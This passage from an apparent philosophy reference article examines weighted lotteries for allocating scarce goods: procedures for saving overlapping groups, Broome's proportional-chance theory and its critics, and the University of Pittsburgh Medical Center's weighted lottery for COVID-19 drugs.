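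*The exclusive composition-sensitive lottery.* This is Vong's own proposal. Each person again divides their baseline chance among their groups, but now a group's part depends on how many relevant companions the person has in it. A companion is relevant if at least one of the person's other groups doesn't include them. Someone who is in all your groups will survive whenever you do, so their presence gives you no reason to support one of your groups over another. (Hausman's verbal definition differs slightly, but his worked examples follow this rule.)

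Bill belongs to AB, ABC and BC. Ann isn't in BC and Chuck isn't in AB, so both are relevant to him. He has one relevant companion in AB, two in ABC and one in BC, so he divides his 1/4 among those groups in the ratio 1:2:1. Ann belongs to AB and ABC. Bill is in both, but Chuck isn't in AB, so only Chuck is relevant to her, and she gives her whole share to ABC. The table shows all the contributions.

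| Person | AB | ABC | BC | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 1/4 | – | – |
| Bill | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/16 | – |
| Chuck | – | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Diane | – | – | – | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 5/16 |

After AB and BC pass on their chances, ABC has 11/16 and CD has 5/16.

*The repeated individualist lottery.* Timmermann's single draw can leave the choice open, because Chuck's name wouldn't tell you whether to save Ann and Bill or Diane. Vong therefore considers a version with further draws. You draw one person, then draw again from the people you can still save along with the first, and continue until only one full group is possible. If you draw Ann or Bill first, you will save ABC, and if you draw Diane first, you will save CD. If you draw Chuck first, you draw again from the other three, and two of them lead to ABC. The chance of saving ABC is therefore

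1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 2/3.

### Groups that cannot win

Hausman's main objection is that the first three procedures give different results if we delete AB and BC before doing the calculations. Whether we list these pairs as options shouldn't matter, because no sensible rescuer would save either pair without the third person.

| Procedure | Chance of ABC with all four groups listed | Chance of ABC with AB and BC deleted first |
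|---|---|---|
| Rescaled proportional | 7/9 | 3/5 |
| Equal composition-sensitive | 2/3 | 5/8 |
| Vong's exclusive lottery | 11/16 | 2/3 |
| Repeated individualist | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Under Vong's lottery, Diane's chance is 5/16 if the groups AB and BC are on the list and 1/3 if they aren't. Hausman finds this implausible. In a bargaining problem, Ann and Bill might get a better deal by threatening to leave together, but here the groups are only the sets of people it is possible to save.

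You could always delete such groups first, but Hausman replies that this doesn't explain why the procedures are sensitive to them or tell us which procedure to use.

He doesn't discuss the repeated individualist lottery, which avoids the problem. If you can save two people together in a smaller group, you can also save them together in any larger group that contains it. Deleting the smaller group therefore never changes who remains eligible for the next draw. This considerable advantage also affects Vong's argument for preferring his own lottery.

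### A thousand people

Vong tests the procedures on larger cases. In one, the claimants are numbered 1 to 1,000, and you can save only one of three groups: 1 to 500, 501 to 1,000, or 2 to 999. The equal composition-sensitive lottery gives the group of 998 slightly less than an even chance, so you are more likely to save 500 people than 998. Vong thinks this result counts decisively against the procedure.

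Hausman's own lottery gives the group of 998 a chance of about 99.6 per cent, although he prints the figure as 96. For example, claimant 2 has one companion in the first half (claimant 1) and 499 in the larger group, not counting people who belong to both, so only 1/500 of claimant 2's share goes to the half. The repeated individualist lottery gives the same chances. If you draw claimant 2 first, you ignore anyone else who belongs to both groups, and the next draw of either claimant 1 or one of those 499 people decides between the groups.

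Vong argues against the repeated individualist lottery with a different case, in which you can save either half of 1,000 claimants or any pair of them. If you draw claimant 300 and then claimant 400, you save the whole first half, since both belong to it, but if you draw 300 and then 600, you can save only those two. The second name has a 499/999 (49.95 per cent) chance of coming from the same half as the first, so you are slightly more likely to save two people than 500. Vong calls a theory that considers this fair "deeply implausible". By contrast, Tank and colleagues calculate that Vong's own lottery saves one of the halves about 66.7 per cent of the time.

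The difference comes from groups that can't win. Claimant 300 has 499 relevant companions in the first half and one in each of 999 pairs, for a total of 1,498. The half therefore gets 499/1,498 of this claimant's share directly. Another 499/1,498 goes first to pairs inside the half and then to the half itself, so the half gets 998/1,498 in total, or about two thirds.

Suppose we delete the pairs inside each half, since you would never save such a pair alone. Claimant 300 then has 499 relevant companions in the half and 500 in the remaining pairs, so the chance of saving a half falls to 499/999, the same as under the repeated individualist lottery. Vong's lottery therefore does better in this case only because of the feature that Hausman criticises.

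### From pairs to triples

In another reply to Vong, Tank and colleagues replace the pairs with triples, so that you can save either half or any three of the 1,000 claimants. There are 166,167,000 triples, and Vong's lottery saves one of the halves only about 25 per cent of the time. They argue that if a result just below 50 per cent makes the individualist lottery deeply implausible, then Vong's lottery is deeply implausible too.

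They give a general formula. Let there be *N* claimants, divided into large groups of *n*, and suppose you can also save any *k* claimants. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. The chance that Vong's lottery saves one of the large groups is

[(*n* − 1) + (*k* − 1) × C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1)] / [(*n* − 1) + (*k* − 1) × C(*N* − 1, *k* − 1)].

For triples, with *N* = 1,000, *n* = 500 and *k* = 3, this is (499 + 248,502)/(499 + 997,002), or about 0.25.

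The repeated individualist lottery saves a large group only if the first *k* names all come from it. The chance of this is simpler:

C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(*N* − 1, *k* − 1).

If we multiply the top and bottom of this second fraction by *k* − 1 and add *n* − 1 to each, we get Vong's formula. The extra *n* − 1 is the part of a person's share that goes directly to the large group. With pairs, it doubles the top of the fraction from 499 to 998. With triples, it only adds 499 to 248,502, so the two lotteries give almost the same result.

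Vong's lottery can also give less than a 50 per cent chance of saving one of the large groups when the smaller groups are pairs. If there are 2,000 claimants in four groups of 500, that chance is about 40 per cent.

But either lottery is a strange choice in these cases, because you could toss a coin between the halves and ignore the pairs or triples. Everyone would then have a 50 per cent chance, and 500 people would certainly survive.

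| Procedure | Pairs: chance of saving a half | Pairs: each person's chance | Triples: chance of saving a half | Triples: each person's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vong's lottery | 67% | 33% | 25% | 13% |
| Repeated individualist | just under 50% | 25% | 25% | 13% |
| Coin toss between the halves | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The coin toss is better for each claimant, so you don't need to add up lives to prefer it. It also gives everyone equal influence, because each person can give their whole share to their own half. Everyone in this case has good reason to reject both of the lotteries that Vong and his critics compare.

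This suggests a further constraint, that we shouldn't use a weighted lottery if another would treat people's claims just as equally and give every claimant a better chance. Hausman requires only that a lottery waste none of the available chances, which rules out saving two people from the same half but not one from each half. The further constraint rules out both. However, it doesn't help when some people belong only to small groups.

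### When the small groups do not overlap

In the earlier case of 500 separate pairs and one group of 500, the large group gets a one-in-three chance. Ignoring the pairs would leave 1,000 people with no chance, much like the excluded islanders in Vong's archipelago example.

Tank and colleagues use the case to test a principle that Vong's criticism of the individualist lottery seems to require. Under this principle, the largest groups together must have a better chance than all the smaller groups together. But each of the 1,000 people in pairs can support only one group, so if everyone has equal influence on the draw, the pairs together must have a two-thirds chance. The lotteries of Kamm, Timmermann and Vong all give this result, so the principle would rule out all three.

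One could instead keep the principle and give up equal influence. Tank and colleagues reject this because they think equal influence is what makes a weighted lottery comparatively fair. Their objection seems right as a point about consistency, but someone who simply wants to save the 500 can take it as a reason to reject weighted lotteries altogether. In this case, we can't avoid the loss of lives by tossing a coin between large groups.

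### Must each largest group have the best chance?

Vong explicitly states a weaker requirement. When several groups are tied for largest, each must have a higher chance than any smaller group. This would allow 500 pairs to have a higher combined chance than the large groups, as long as each pair had a lower chance than each large group.

Tank and colleagues prove that even this requirement conflicts with equal influence. In their example there are six claimants. You can save any three of the first four, which makes four possible trios, or you can save the last two together. The proof has three steps:

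1. The last two people belong only to the pair, so their baseline chances both go to it. The pair's chance is 2/6.
2. The remaining 4/6 goes to the four trios. Swapping the names of the first four people leaves the list of trios unchanged, so a lottery that ignores names must give each trio the same chance.
3. Each trio therefore has a chance of 1/6, which is less than the pair's 1/3.

No lottery in which names make no difference and everyone has an equal influence can avoid this result. The rescaled proportional lottery gives each trio a higher chance than the pair, 3/14 against 2/14, but only by counting each of the first four people three times and each of the last two once. Each of the first four would then have a 9/14 chance of survival and each of the last two a 1/7 chance, compared with 1/2 and 1/3 if everyone had an equal influence.

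Giving up Vong's requirement doesn't seem a great loss, because you would still save a trio two thirds of the time. No single trio has a high chance, because four trios divide the support of the same four people. Adding more versions of an option can lower each version's chance without lowering the chance that you will save three people.

Tank and colleagues conclude that we should judge absolute fairness only by degree, using their ratio of expected survivors to the most people we could save. A strict requirement can make a lottery's fairness depend on a tiny difference, such as whether the chance of saving a half is 49.9 or 50.1 per cent, yet treat lotteries at 51 and 99 per cent alike. They accept that thresholds are sometimes useful in practice, since a hospital might exclude patients whose chance of survival is below 30 per cent, but they see no such practical reason for a threshold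 when comparing theories.

By Tank and colleagues' measure, Vong's lottery scores about 0.67 with pairs and the repeated individualist lottery scores about 0.50. With triples, the scores are 0.2541 and 0.2538. They say they could not construct any case in which the individualist lottery does better.

A small change to their example provides one. Suppose you can save either half, or any triple *that includes people from both halves*. Claimant 300 still has 499 relevant companions in the first half, but now belongs to 374,250 triples, each with two relevant companions. Vong's lottery therefore has only a 499/748,999 chance of saving a half, or about 0.07 per cent. The repeated individualist lottery still saves a half about 25 per cent of the time, because removing the triples that lie within a single half doesn't affect it. On average, Vong's lottery saves about three people (a score of 0.007)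 and the individualist lottery saves about 127 (a score of 0.254).

We get the same figures if we start with all the triples and delete those that can't win, so Hausman's simple remedy works very badly for Vong's lottery in this case. Keeping the extra triples doesn't defend the lottery any better, because it then saves far more people only when the rescuer has options that nobody should take.

### Judging the two kinds of fairness separately

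Hausman thinks we should ask which distribution is fairest comparatively and which is fairest absolutely, then decide how much each kind of fairness matters for the good being distributed. He thinks it is a mistake to look for one formula that combines the two in every context.

In the case with a group of 998, Broome's view of comparative fairness favours a coin toss between the two halves, which gives all 1,000 people an equal chance. Absolute fairness favours saving the 998. If the good is a life-saving medicine, Hausman would give it to the 998 outright. If it is a seat at a presidential inauguration, he thinks equal treatment may matter more than letting almost twice as many people attend. He suggests that both considerations might need to affect how COVID-19 vaccines are allocated.

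The examples are persuasive. Vong's lottery gives claimants 1 and 1,000 about a 0.2 per cent chance whether they want medicine or seats. If they want medicine, this is hardly better for them than no chance, and it slightly increases the risk to everyone else. It seems unnecessarily harsh when they want seats. The repeated individualist lottery has the same defect.

However, separating the two kinds of fairness doesn't settle what comparative fairness requires. Hausman suggests making people's chances as equal as possible, or making the smallest chance as large as possible. These can give different answers in his four-person example. An even chance for ABC and CD maximises the smallest chance, but making all four people's chances as equal as possible, measured by variance, gives ABC 6/11 and CD 5/11. The answers differ because Chuck is certain to survive, so raising Ann's and Bill's chances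 brings them closer to his. If we leave Chuck out, as Hausman thinks we arguably should, both measures favour an even chance.

Hausman and Vong also disagree at a more basic level, because Hausman's measures concern people's chances of getting the good, while Vong's standard concerns their influence on the draw. Someone who accepts Vong's standard could regard the repeated individualist lottery as comparatively fair already, even though it gives ABC a 2/3 chance. Hausman would see the departure from even chances as a drawback that some other consideration must justify.

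His approach also leaves a lot to the decision-maker's judgment. A rescuer who decides in each case how much equality matters may be tempted to pick the weighting that favours a preferred group, and the people left behind would find this hard to check. An institution could reduce the risk by deciding in advance which procedure to use for each kind of good. It might always give vaccines to the largest group it can reach but hold a draw for theatre seats. This would be compatible with Hausman's objection, which is to using the same compromise for every good.

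## Should a stronger claim get a larger chance?

In the rescue cases so far, everyone has an equally strong claim, and people's chances differ only because some of them can survive together. Claims can also differ in strength. One patient may need a medicine to stay alive while another needs it to save a finger, or one of two colleagues may have done most of the work that earned a reward. Some philosophers think the person with the stronger claim should get the good without a lottery. Broome's theory of fairness gives the weaker claimant a chance too.

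### Claims in proportion

In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) argued that utilitarianism can't adequately explain when fairness calls for a random choice. In 1990 he developed his own explanation, which is that fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Equal claims therefore call for equal treatment.

A claim may come from need, from a right, from a debt of gratitude, or from several of these. Its strength also depends on what it is a claim to. A young patient has a stronger claim to a scarce medicine than an old patient if patients have a claim to a reasonably long life, but the two claims may be equal if patients have a claim only to medical attention. Broome's theory doesn't settle such questions.

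If a good is divisible, each person should get a share that matches their claim. If it isn't, Broome suggests a lottery in which the chances match. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, states the rule as a formula, which for a single indivisible good is

a person's chance = strength of that person's claim / sum of the strengths of all the claims.

Suppose Maria and Tom finish a shared task early, and one of them can go home while the other has to stay. Maria did three times as much work as Tom, and an afternoon off would benefit them equally. Their claims are in the ratio 3 to 1, so Maria gets a 75 per cent chance of going home and Tom gets 25 per cent.

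There are two ways to read Broome's idea that a chance is a surrogate for satisfaction. On the first, a chance is a portion of the good, so Tom receives a quarter of an afternoon off in the form of a probability. Henning objected that a chance of rescue isn't an extra benefit on top of the rescue. Christian Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, thinks Broome never held this view. Dividing a good into probabilities doesn't divide the good, since one person still ends up with all of it. On the second reading, which is Piller's, a lottery partly satisfies the *requirement of fairness*, because the chances you give people are one of the ways you treat them, but it need not partly satisfy anybody's claim.

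Piller's reading makes the theory easier to defend, although Broome's own wording suggests the other one. Broome wrote in 1990 that a lottery helps only if a chance counts as a surrogate satisfaction of the person's claim. On either reading, the lottery is second best, because Maria and Tom would be treated perfectly fairly only if the afternoon off could be split 3 to 1 between them, or if both had to stay.

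### Why should the weaker claimant ever win?

If Tom wins the draw, he goes home and Maria, who did most of the work, stays. Broome accepts this risk because he thinks "weaker claims must not simply be overridden by stronger ones". The idea is attractive when the good can be divided. If the reward were £80 instead of an afternoon off, giving £60 to Maria and £20 to Tom would seem fair, and giving Maria all £80 would seem unfair to Tom. Someone who would give Maria the afternoon off without a draw needs to explain why Tom's claim matters when the reward is money but not when it is time off.

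One could say that dividing the money gives both people what they are due, while a lottery gives one person more than their share and the other nothing. It isn't obvious that a rule for dividing money should also apply to chances.

The philosopher Brad Hooker makes this objection with a case of very unequal claims. You need a medicine to save your life, and he needs it to save his little finger. If a life matters a thousand times more than a finger, proportional chances would give him roughly one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine, and you would die if he got it. Hooker thinks it would be completely fair to give you the medicine without a draw.

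Piller points out that the example mixes fairness with the amount of good done, because saving a life does far more good than saving a finger. He therefore prefers the case of two colleagues who would benefit equally. He still thinks it would be unfair to send home a colleague who had done much less of the work. This gives Hooker's verdict some support even when the amount of good is the same.

Small differences are harder for Hooker. If claims are reasons for giving someone a good, and you should always act on the stronger reasons, it doesn't matter how much stronger they are. So Maria would go home if she had worked for four hours and Tom for three hours and fifty-nine minutes. Broome found it implausible that a person who is "slightly – even minutely – less needy" should have no chance at all. He added that if you drew lots only between exactly equal claims, any difference in strength,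 however small, would outweigh the fairness of a lottery, and fairness seems more important than that. Piller finds this convincing but admits that it won't convince Hooker, who denies that a lottery between unequal claims is fair.

A stricter view than Broome's is that fairness in the result always comes first and fairness in the procedure only breaks ties. This avoids weighing the two against each other, but it also means Maria goes home for the sake of one minute's work.

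The small-difference argument shows at most that Tom's chance should fall gradually as his claim gets weaker, not that chances should be *proportional* to claims. You could instead make the chances proportional to the squares of the claims. Claims of 51 and 49 would then get chances of 52 and 48 per cent, but Maria would have a 90 per cent chance against Tom, and Hooker's finger would have about one chance in a million against your life. This rule handles both sorts of case fairly well. But nobody would divide £80 that way, so it loses the connection with fair shares that made proportional chances attractive.

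Wu (2022), in *Fairness as comparative desert*, finds several problems in Broome's theory but keeps the requirement of proportional satisfaction, restated in terms of what people deserve. Desert fits the case of Maria and Tom well but the medicine case less well, because a dying patient doesn't seem to *deserve* treatment more than someone with an injured finger does.

### How unfair is the wrong chance?

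Piller argues that Broome's theory doesn't commit him to holding a lottery in cases like Hooker's. A weighted lottery is a fair procedure, but it risks an unfair result, and the result is worse if a much weaker claim wins. When the claims are 51 to 49, Piller thinks denying the weaker claimant a 49 per cent chance is worse than this risk. When they are 90 to 10, he thinks the risk is worse, so the stronger claimant should get the good outright. Broome recommends lotteries when claims are equal or roughly equal.

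Van Gils replies that we should consider how likely each unfair result is, as well as how bad it would be. He treats the good as 100 units and measures a result's unfairness by how much the winner gets beyond their due. With claims of 90 and 10, the excess is 10 units if the stronger claimant wins and 90 if the weaker one does. Their chances of winning are 90% and 10%, so each possibility contributes 9 units to the expected unfairness. With claims of 51 and 49, each contributes 24.99. Van Gils infers that, as far as results are concerned, the case for a lottery is stronger when the claims are far apart.

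This is the wrong comparison, because giving the good to the stronger claimant also has an unfair result. We need to know how much unfairness the lottery adds. The table gives the figures in van Gils's units.

| Claims | Unfairness of giving it to the stronger | Expected unfairness of the lottery's result | Added by the lottery | Chance the weaker would lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 49 | 49.98 | 0.98 | 49 |
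| 75 to 25 | 25 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 90 to 10 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 10 |

When the claims are close, the lottery adds very little unfairness to the result, and the weaker claimant would lose a large chance without it. At 90 to 10, the added unfairness and the lost chance are much closer in size. So Piller is right that the case for a lottery gets weaker as the claims move apart. But if a point of lost chance is as bad as a unit of unfairness in the result, the lottery is always better. Let *p* be the stronger claimant's proportional chance, written as a fraction. The lottery adds (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) to the unfairness of the result, and without it the weaker claimant would lose a chance of 1 − *p*. The added unfairness is always smaller than the lost chance, because 2*p* − 1 is less than one.

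Piller's conclusion requires giving unfair results more weight. If they count twice as much as lost chances, you should hold a lottery when *p* is below 3/4 and give the good outright when *p* is above 3/4. Maria and Tom's case is then exactly on the borderline. Piller acknowledges that this judgement comes from outside Broome's theory, and it is hard to see what else could settle the matter.

The answer also depends on how we measure the unfairness of giving someone the wrong chance. Vong (2017), in *Measuring a Neglected Type of Lottery Unfairness*, considers someone who gets a 40 per cent chance when 50 per cent would be fairest. He proposes four criteria for measuring this unfairness and defends a measure he calls the Asymmetrical Proportional View.

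Measuring a lost chance as a proportion can give a very different result from measuring it in percentage points. Someone who gets 40 per cent instead of 50 loses a fifth of the chance they were due, while someone who gets nothing instead of 10 per cent loses all of it, though both lose ten points. A coin toss would take 25 points from Maria, a third of her chance, and sending her home outright would take 25 points from Tom, his whole chance. If proportions matter, the coin toss wrongs Maria less than the direct choice wrongs Tom.

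Van Gils considers both measures, along with one that adds the stronger claimant's unfair gain to the weaker claimant's loss. He concludes that Broome's theory always favours a weighted lottery when you can't withhold the good. A proportional measure of lost chances supports this, but in Hooker's case it seems to exaggerate what the man with the injured finger loses. On that measure, excluding him would be as unfair as excluding someone with a 49 per cent claim, because each would lose his entire chance.

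### Putting a number on a claim

Fumagalli's worry that doctors may not know how much two claims differ in strength also applies to Broome's theory. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood call this the calculation objection and argue that fairness can't require us to calculate chances from strengths we can't measure.

Sharadin replies that we only need relative strengths. If two patients will each die without a medicine, we can give them equal chances without knowing how strong either claim is. If one claim is twice as strong as another, the chances are 2/3 and 1/3, whatever their absolute strengths. He also notes that the objection would apply to divisible goods, where even Broome's critics usually accept proportional shares. In any case, he thinks a theory of fairness can require us to treat claims in proportion to their strength without specifying how to measure it.

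Sharadin is right about what a theory of fairness has to contain, but the person running the draw still has to choose a number. "Twice as strong" makes sense only on a *ratio scale*, such as length or weight, where zero means none of the thing. On an *interval scale*, such as temperature in Celsius, we can compare differences, but the zero point is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

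Weighting a lottery by strength of claim depends on the ratios between claims, and an interval scale doesn't supply these because its zero point is arbitrary. Suppose two claims score 60 and 20 on such a scale, which would give chances of 75 and 25 per cent. If we had put the zero point 20 points lower, the claims would score 80 and 40, and the chances would be 67 and 33 per cent. Standard utility theory measures a person's preferences on an interval scale, so it doesn't supply the ratios either. It also doesn't tell us how to compare one person's claim with another's. Someone who wanted to weight a draw for control of a shared AI by people's stakes would have both problems.

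Maria and Tom's case is easier because hours of work have a natural zero, so we can compare their hours as a ratio. But we still have to assume that the strength of a claim is proportional to the hours worked.

Piller suggests that where comparisons are rough, a range of chances might be acceptable. If one person might lose an arm and another a finger, he guesses that the first person's chance should lie between about 75 and 98 per cent. The organiser could pick a number from this range at random and then hold a lottery with those odds, but that is equivalent to holding a single lottery at the average. If every number in the range is equally likely, the person who might lose an arm has an 86.5 per cent chance, so this method turns a rough comparison into a precise figure. It may be more honest to say that any chance in the range is acceptable and that the organiser has to choose one.

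### A life against a thousand headaches

Now suppose that one person will die without a medicine, and that the same supply could instead cure a thousand people's headaches. Let the dying person's claim have a strength of 100 and each headache a strength of 1. If people who can benefit together may add up their claims, the headache group has a total of 1,000 and its chance is

1,000 / (1,000 + 100) = 1,000/1,100, or about 91 per cent.

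The dying person has a 9 per cent chance, which is hard to accept. Timmermann's method of drawing one person doesn't add up the headaches, but it gives the same chances if each person has tickets in proportion to their claim. The dying person would hold 100 of the 1,100 tickets, and drawing any of the other thousand would lead you to cure all the headaches, since the winner's companions could share the medicine.

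A life is surely worth more than a hundred headaches, but a higher value only raises the number of headaches needed to produce the same result. If a life is worth a million headaches, ten million sufferers would still get a 91 per cent chance. Squaring each claim before adding, as in the compromise suggested above, has a similar effect. A life worth a hundred headaches then counts for 10,000, so the thousand sufferers have only a 9 per cent chance, but a million sufferers would have a 99 per cent chance.

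Adding up claims and satisfying the larger total has the same problem. It would cure the thousand headaches for certain, which is worse for the dying person than a lottery. But with only fifty headaches, the dying person's claim is greater than the total, so simple addition would save their life without a draw. The lottery would give the headaches a chance of 50/150, or one third. Letting someone die to cure fifty headaches seems wrong on almost any view, and running a one-in-three risk of it seems reckless.

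The usual remedy is to exclude claims that are too weak to compete with the strongest one. Scanlon thinks you should rescue a man called Jones from severe pain even if this interrupts a World Cup broadcast, however many people are watching. On the Relevance View, you may add up claims only if each is strong enough on its own to be relevant to the claim on the other side. The viewers' claims are too weak, so their number makes no difference. A lottery based on this view would give such claims no weight.

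This deals with the headaches, but it abandons Broome's requirement that weaker claims get some satisfaction. It also introduces a cut-off. Suppose you exclude any claim with less than a tenth of the strength of the strongest, which is one person's claim to have their life saved, with a strength of 100. A thousand people with claims of strength 10 would have a total of 10,000, and so a 99 per cent chance. If their illness were slightly milder and their claims had a strength of 9.9, they would have no chance.

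Another problem arises when there are more than two groups. Van Gils argues that every version of the Relevance View works only for two. For example, suppose you can save either one person's arm, with a claim of strength 20, or the fingers of twenty people, with claims of strength 3 each. The finger claims count because 3 is more than a tenth of 20. They total 60, so the fingers get a 75 per cent chance and the arm gets 25 per cent. If you could instead save someone's life, with a claim of strength 100, the finger claims would fall below a tenth of the strongest claim and no longer count. The life would get an 83 per cent chance, the arm 17 per cent, and the fingers none.

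It makes sense for everyone's chance to fall when another claimant arrives, but that doesn't explain why the finger group should go from having three times the arm's chance to having none, when neither of those claims has changed. We might compare the groups two at a time instead. The fingers should then have three times the arm's chance and the life five times the arm's chance, so the fingers should have three fifths of the life's chance. But the remedy gives them none. All of these conditions can be met only if the fingers and the arm both get zero, which the comparison between the arm and the life rules out.

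Van Gils would rather give up the exclusion. His mixed solution applies to any number of groups, but he admits it can't support Scanlon's verdict about Jones. For lotteries, exclusion seems worth its drawbacks at the extremes, where nobody thinks a headache competes with a life. It works badly for claims of intermediate strength, where the exact position of the cut-off can determine who gets a chance.

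### What is a chance worth?

The weights might instead come from the value of chances themselves. Stefánsson argues in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* that raising someone's chance of survival by a given amount usually matters more, morally, when their chance is low. Raising a person's chance from zero to one half does more good than raising it from one half to one. If two patients have equal claims to a kidney, a coin toss is therefore better than giving it to either outright.

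Stefánsson uses the same idea to explain why we might rescue a trapped miner, who will otherwise die, rather than reduce the risk of death for each of a hundred other miners by almost one percentage point. Both options save about one life on average. But the rescue gives a good chance of survival to a miner who had none, while the others already had good chances.

His argument concerns people with equal claims, so it doesn't determine what chances Maria and Tom should get. We can extend it with a simple model of a fair bias towards the stronger claimant. Let *v*(*p*) be the moral value of giving someone a chance *p*, with *v*(0) = 0 and *v*(1) = 1, and multiply it by the strength of their claim. Maria's chance should then be the *p* that maximizes 3*v*(*p*) + *v*(1 − *p*). The table shows the result for three versions of *v*, all with diminishing value.

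| Value of a chance *p* | Value of a half chance | Best chance for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| 2*p* − *p*² | 0.75 | 75% |
| √*p* | 0.71 | 90% |
| (5*p* − *p*²)/4 | 0.56 | 100% |

The first version gives chances in proportion to the claims. The derivative of 3(2*p* − *p*²) + (1 − *p*²) is 6 − 8*p*, which is zero when *p*, Maria's chance, is 3/4. If we replace Maria with five people whose claims are each as strong as Tom's, the same function gives them a 5/6 chance, because it is another form of the earlier compromise between equal chances and the number of survivors. The second version gives chances in proportion to the squares of the claims. In the third, the value of a chance diminishes too slowly to justify a lottery when one claim is three times as strong as the other, although it would still favour a coin toss between equal claims.

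So the diminishing value of chances supports *equal* chances for equal claims fairly robustly, but it doesn't support any particular weights for unequal ones. Stefánsson also suggests that the value of extra chance may rise again when someone is close to certain survival, which would be a further reason to give the good outright to a much stronger claimant. And he allows that other considerations, including the importance of saving someone for sure, might override the value of chances.

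The economist Peter Diamond appealed to the value of a fair draw to challenge John Harsanyi's well-known argument for utilitarianism. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) explain in *Fairness and risk attitudes* that the dispute depends on a principle called State Dominance, which says that one option is at least as good as another overall if its outcome is at least as good however the uncertainty turns out. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two patients gets the kidney. If it doesn't matter which of them gets it, the principle implies that the toss is exactly as good as giving it to the first patient outright, but Diamond thought the toss was better.

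A weighted lottery conflicts with the principle even more sharply. Suppose it would be better for Maria to go home than for Tom to. Sending her home outright is then as good as the lottery if she would have won, and better if Tom would have won. A supporter of the lottery therefore has to say that giving Tom a chance makes up for the worse result when he wins, since the lottery isn't just breaking a tie between equally good results.

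Bradley and Stefánsson examine which theories of risk could account for this kind of value. A half chance of a kidney would have to be worth more than half as much as the kidney, either to the patient or to the person allocating it, but someone with ordinary risk aversion values a half chance at less than half as much as the kidney. They find that rank-dependent theories, which weight each outcome by its rank among the possible outcomes, can explain Diamond's judgement only with rather ad hoc assumptions. On their preferred theory, chance-sensitive utility, people can care about chances in themselves, so an allocator who dislikes inequality can prefer to spread chances as well as goods. This explains equal chances for the two patients, but to get Tom's 25 per cent we would again have to specify how much a chance matters compared with the result.

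### When there are several goods to allocate

Computer scientists and economists who study fair division usually start with the weights, which they call *entitlements*, and ask how to allocate indivisible items among people whose entitlements differ. They distinguish fairness *ex ante*, which concerns people's chances before a draw, from fairness *ex post*, which concerns what they end up with.

*Best of Both Worlds Fairness under Entitlements* (Aziz, Ganguly and Micha, 2023) shows that fairness *ex ante* and fairness *ex post* can conflict. In its example, one person has an entitlement of 0.6 and another 0.4, and there are two items that both people value equally. Fairness *ex ante* requires the first person to get more than the second on average, but a standard test of fairness *ex post* rules this out because it allows only one result, one item each. Under this test, one person may envy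 another only if removing an item from the other's bundle, or giving the envious person a copy of it, would end the envy. If the first person got both items, a copy would leave the second with 1/0.4 = 2.5 items per unit of entitlement, still fewer than the first person's 2/0.6 = 3.3.

Aziz and colleagues respond by relaxing the test slightly, so that an allocation passes if moving one item from one person to the other would end the envy. They use a procedure in which people "eat" their favourite remaining items at speeds proportional to their entitlements. The fraction of an item that each person eats becomes their chance of getting it, and a lottery then assigns whole items with these chances. In the example, the first person gets both items with probability 0.2, and otherwise each person gets one. On average the first gets 1.2 items and the second 0.8, in proportion to their entitlements.

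Two separate draws at 60 to 40 would produce the same averages, but the outcomes would vary much more. The first person would get both items 36 per cent of the time, and the second would get both 16 per cent of the time. The eating procedure prevents the sort of result that troubled Hooker and Piller, in which the person with the smaller entitlement takes everything. It can't do this when there is only one item, because it would then give the two people chances of 60 and 40 per cent, and the person with the smaller entitlement would sometimes win.

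## How have weighted lotteries been run, and do people accept them?

In the spring of 2020, hospitals in western Pennsylvania didn't have enough remdesivir, an antiviral drug, for all their COVID-19 patients, so they held a weighted lottery to decide who got it. White, McCreary, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics*, believe this was the first use of a weighted lottery to allocate scarce treatments in clinical medicine. The same hospital system, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), later held a much larger lottery for an antibody drug. Each patient needed a separate course, so the question of whether larger groups should get larger chances didn't arise. The organisers weighted people's chances by their circumstances, which is closer to Broome's idea that stronger claims should get larger chances.

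### Remdesivir, one patient at a time

The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020) explains how to calculate each patient's chance. A hospital starts with an ordinary patient's chance, which is the number of courses it has divided by the number of eligible patients it expects. It then adjusts that chance for three features. The table shows the results when there are 25 courses for every 100 patients.

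| Patient | Multiplier | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| No special feature | 1 | 25% |
| Lives in a disadvantaged neighbourhood | 1.25 | 31% |
| Essential worker | 1.25 | 31% |
| Both of these | 1.5 | 38% |
| Likely to die within a year from another condition | 0.5 | 13% |
| Likely to die within a year, with one of the two increases | 0.75 | 19% |

A neighbourhood is disadvantaged if it ranks among the most deprived 30% on the Area Deprivation Index, which combines measures of poverty, education, employment and housing. Essential workers include bus drivers, grocery clerks and custodians as well as nurses. UPMC later halved the chances of patients who were already on a ventilator or a machine that oxygenates the blood, because new evidence suggested that they benefited less. From June 2020, pregnancy also raised a patient's chance, according to slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2024).

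Each patient entered the lottery only once. Staff drew a number from 1 to 100 for each patient, who got the drug if the number was no higher than their percentage chance. White and colleagues give the example of a nurse's aide from a poor neighbourhood, whose job and address raise his chance from the ordinary 50 per cent that week to 75 per cent. His number is 11, so he gets the drug.

Separate draws are easy to run when patients arrive on different days, but they don't guarantee that the number of winners matches the supply. The multipliers make this slightly worse because they don't average one. Among UPMC's patients, 45 per cent lived in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, 20 per cent were essential workers and 9 per cent were likely to die within a year. With the three original weights, the average multiplier is therefore

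1 + 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.09 = 1.12.

A hospital with 25 courses for 100 such patients would promise 28 on average. It could avoid this by lowering the starting chance from 25 per cent to 22.4 per cent. UPMC chose to set the chances slightly high so that no courses would go unused, and it ran out for the last three days of the shortage.

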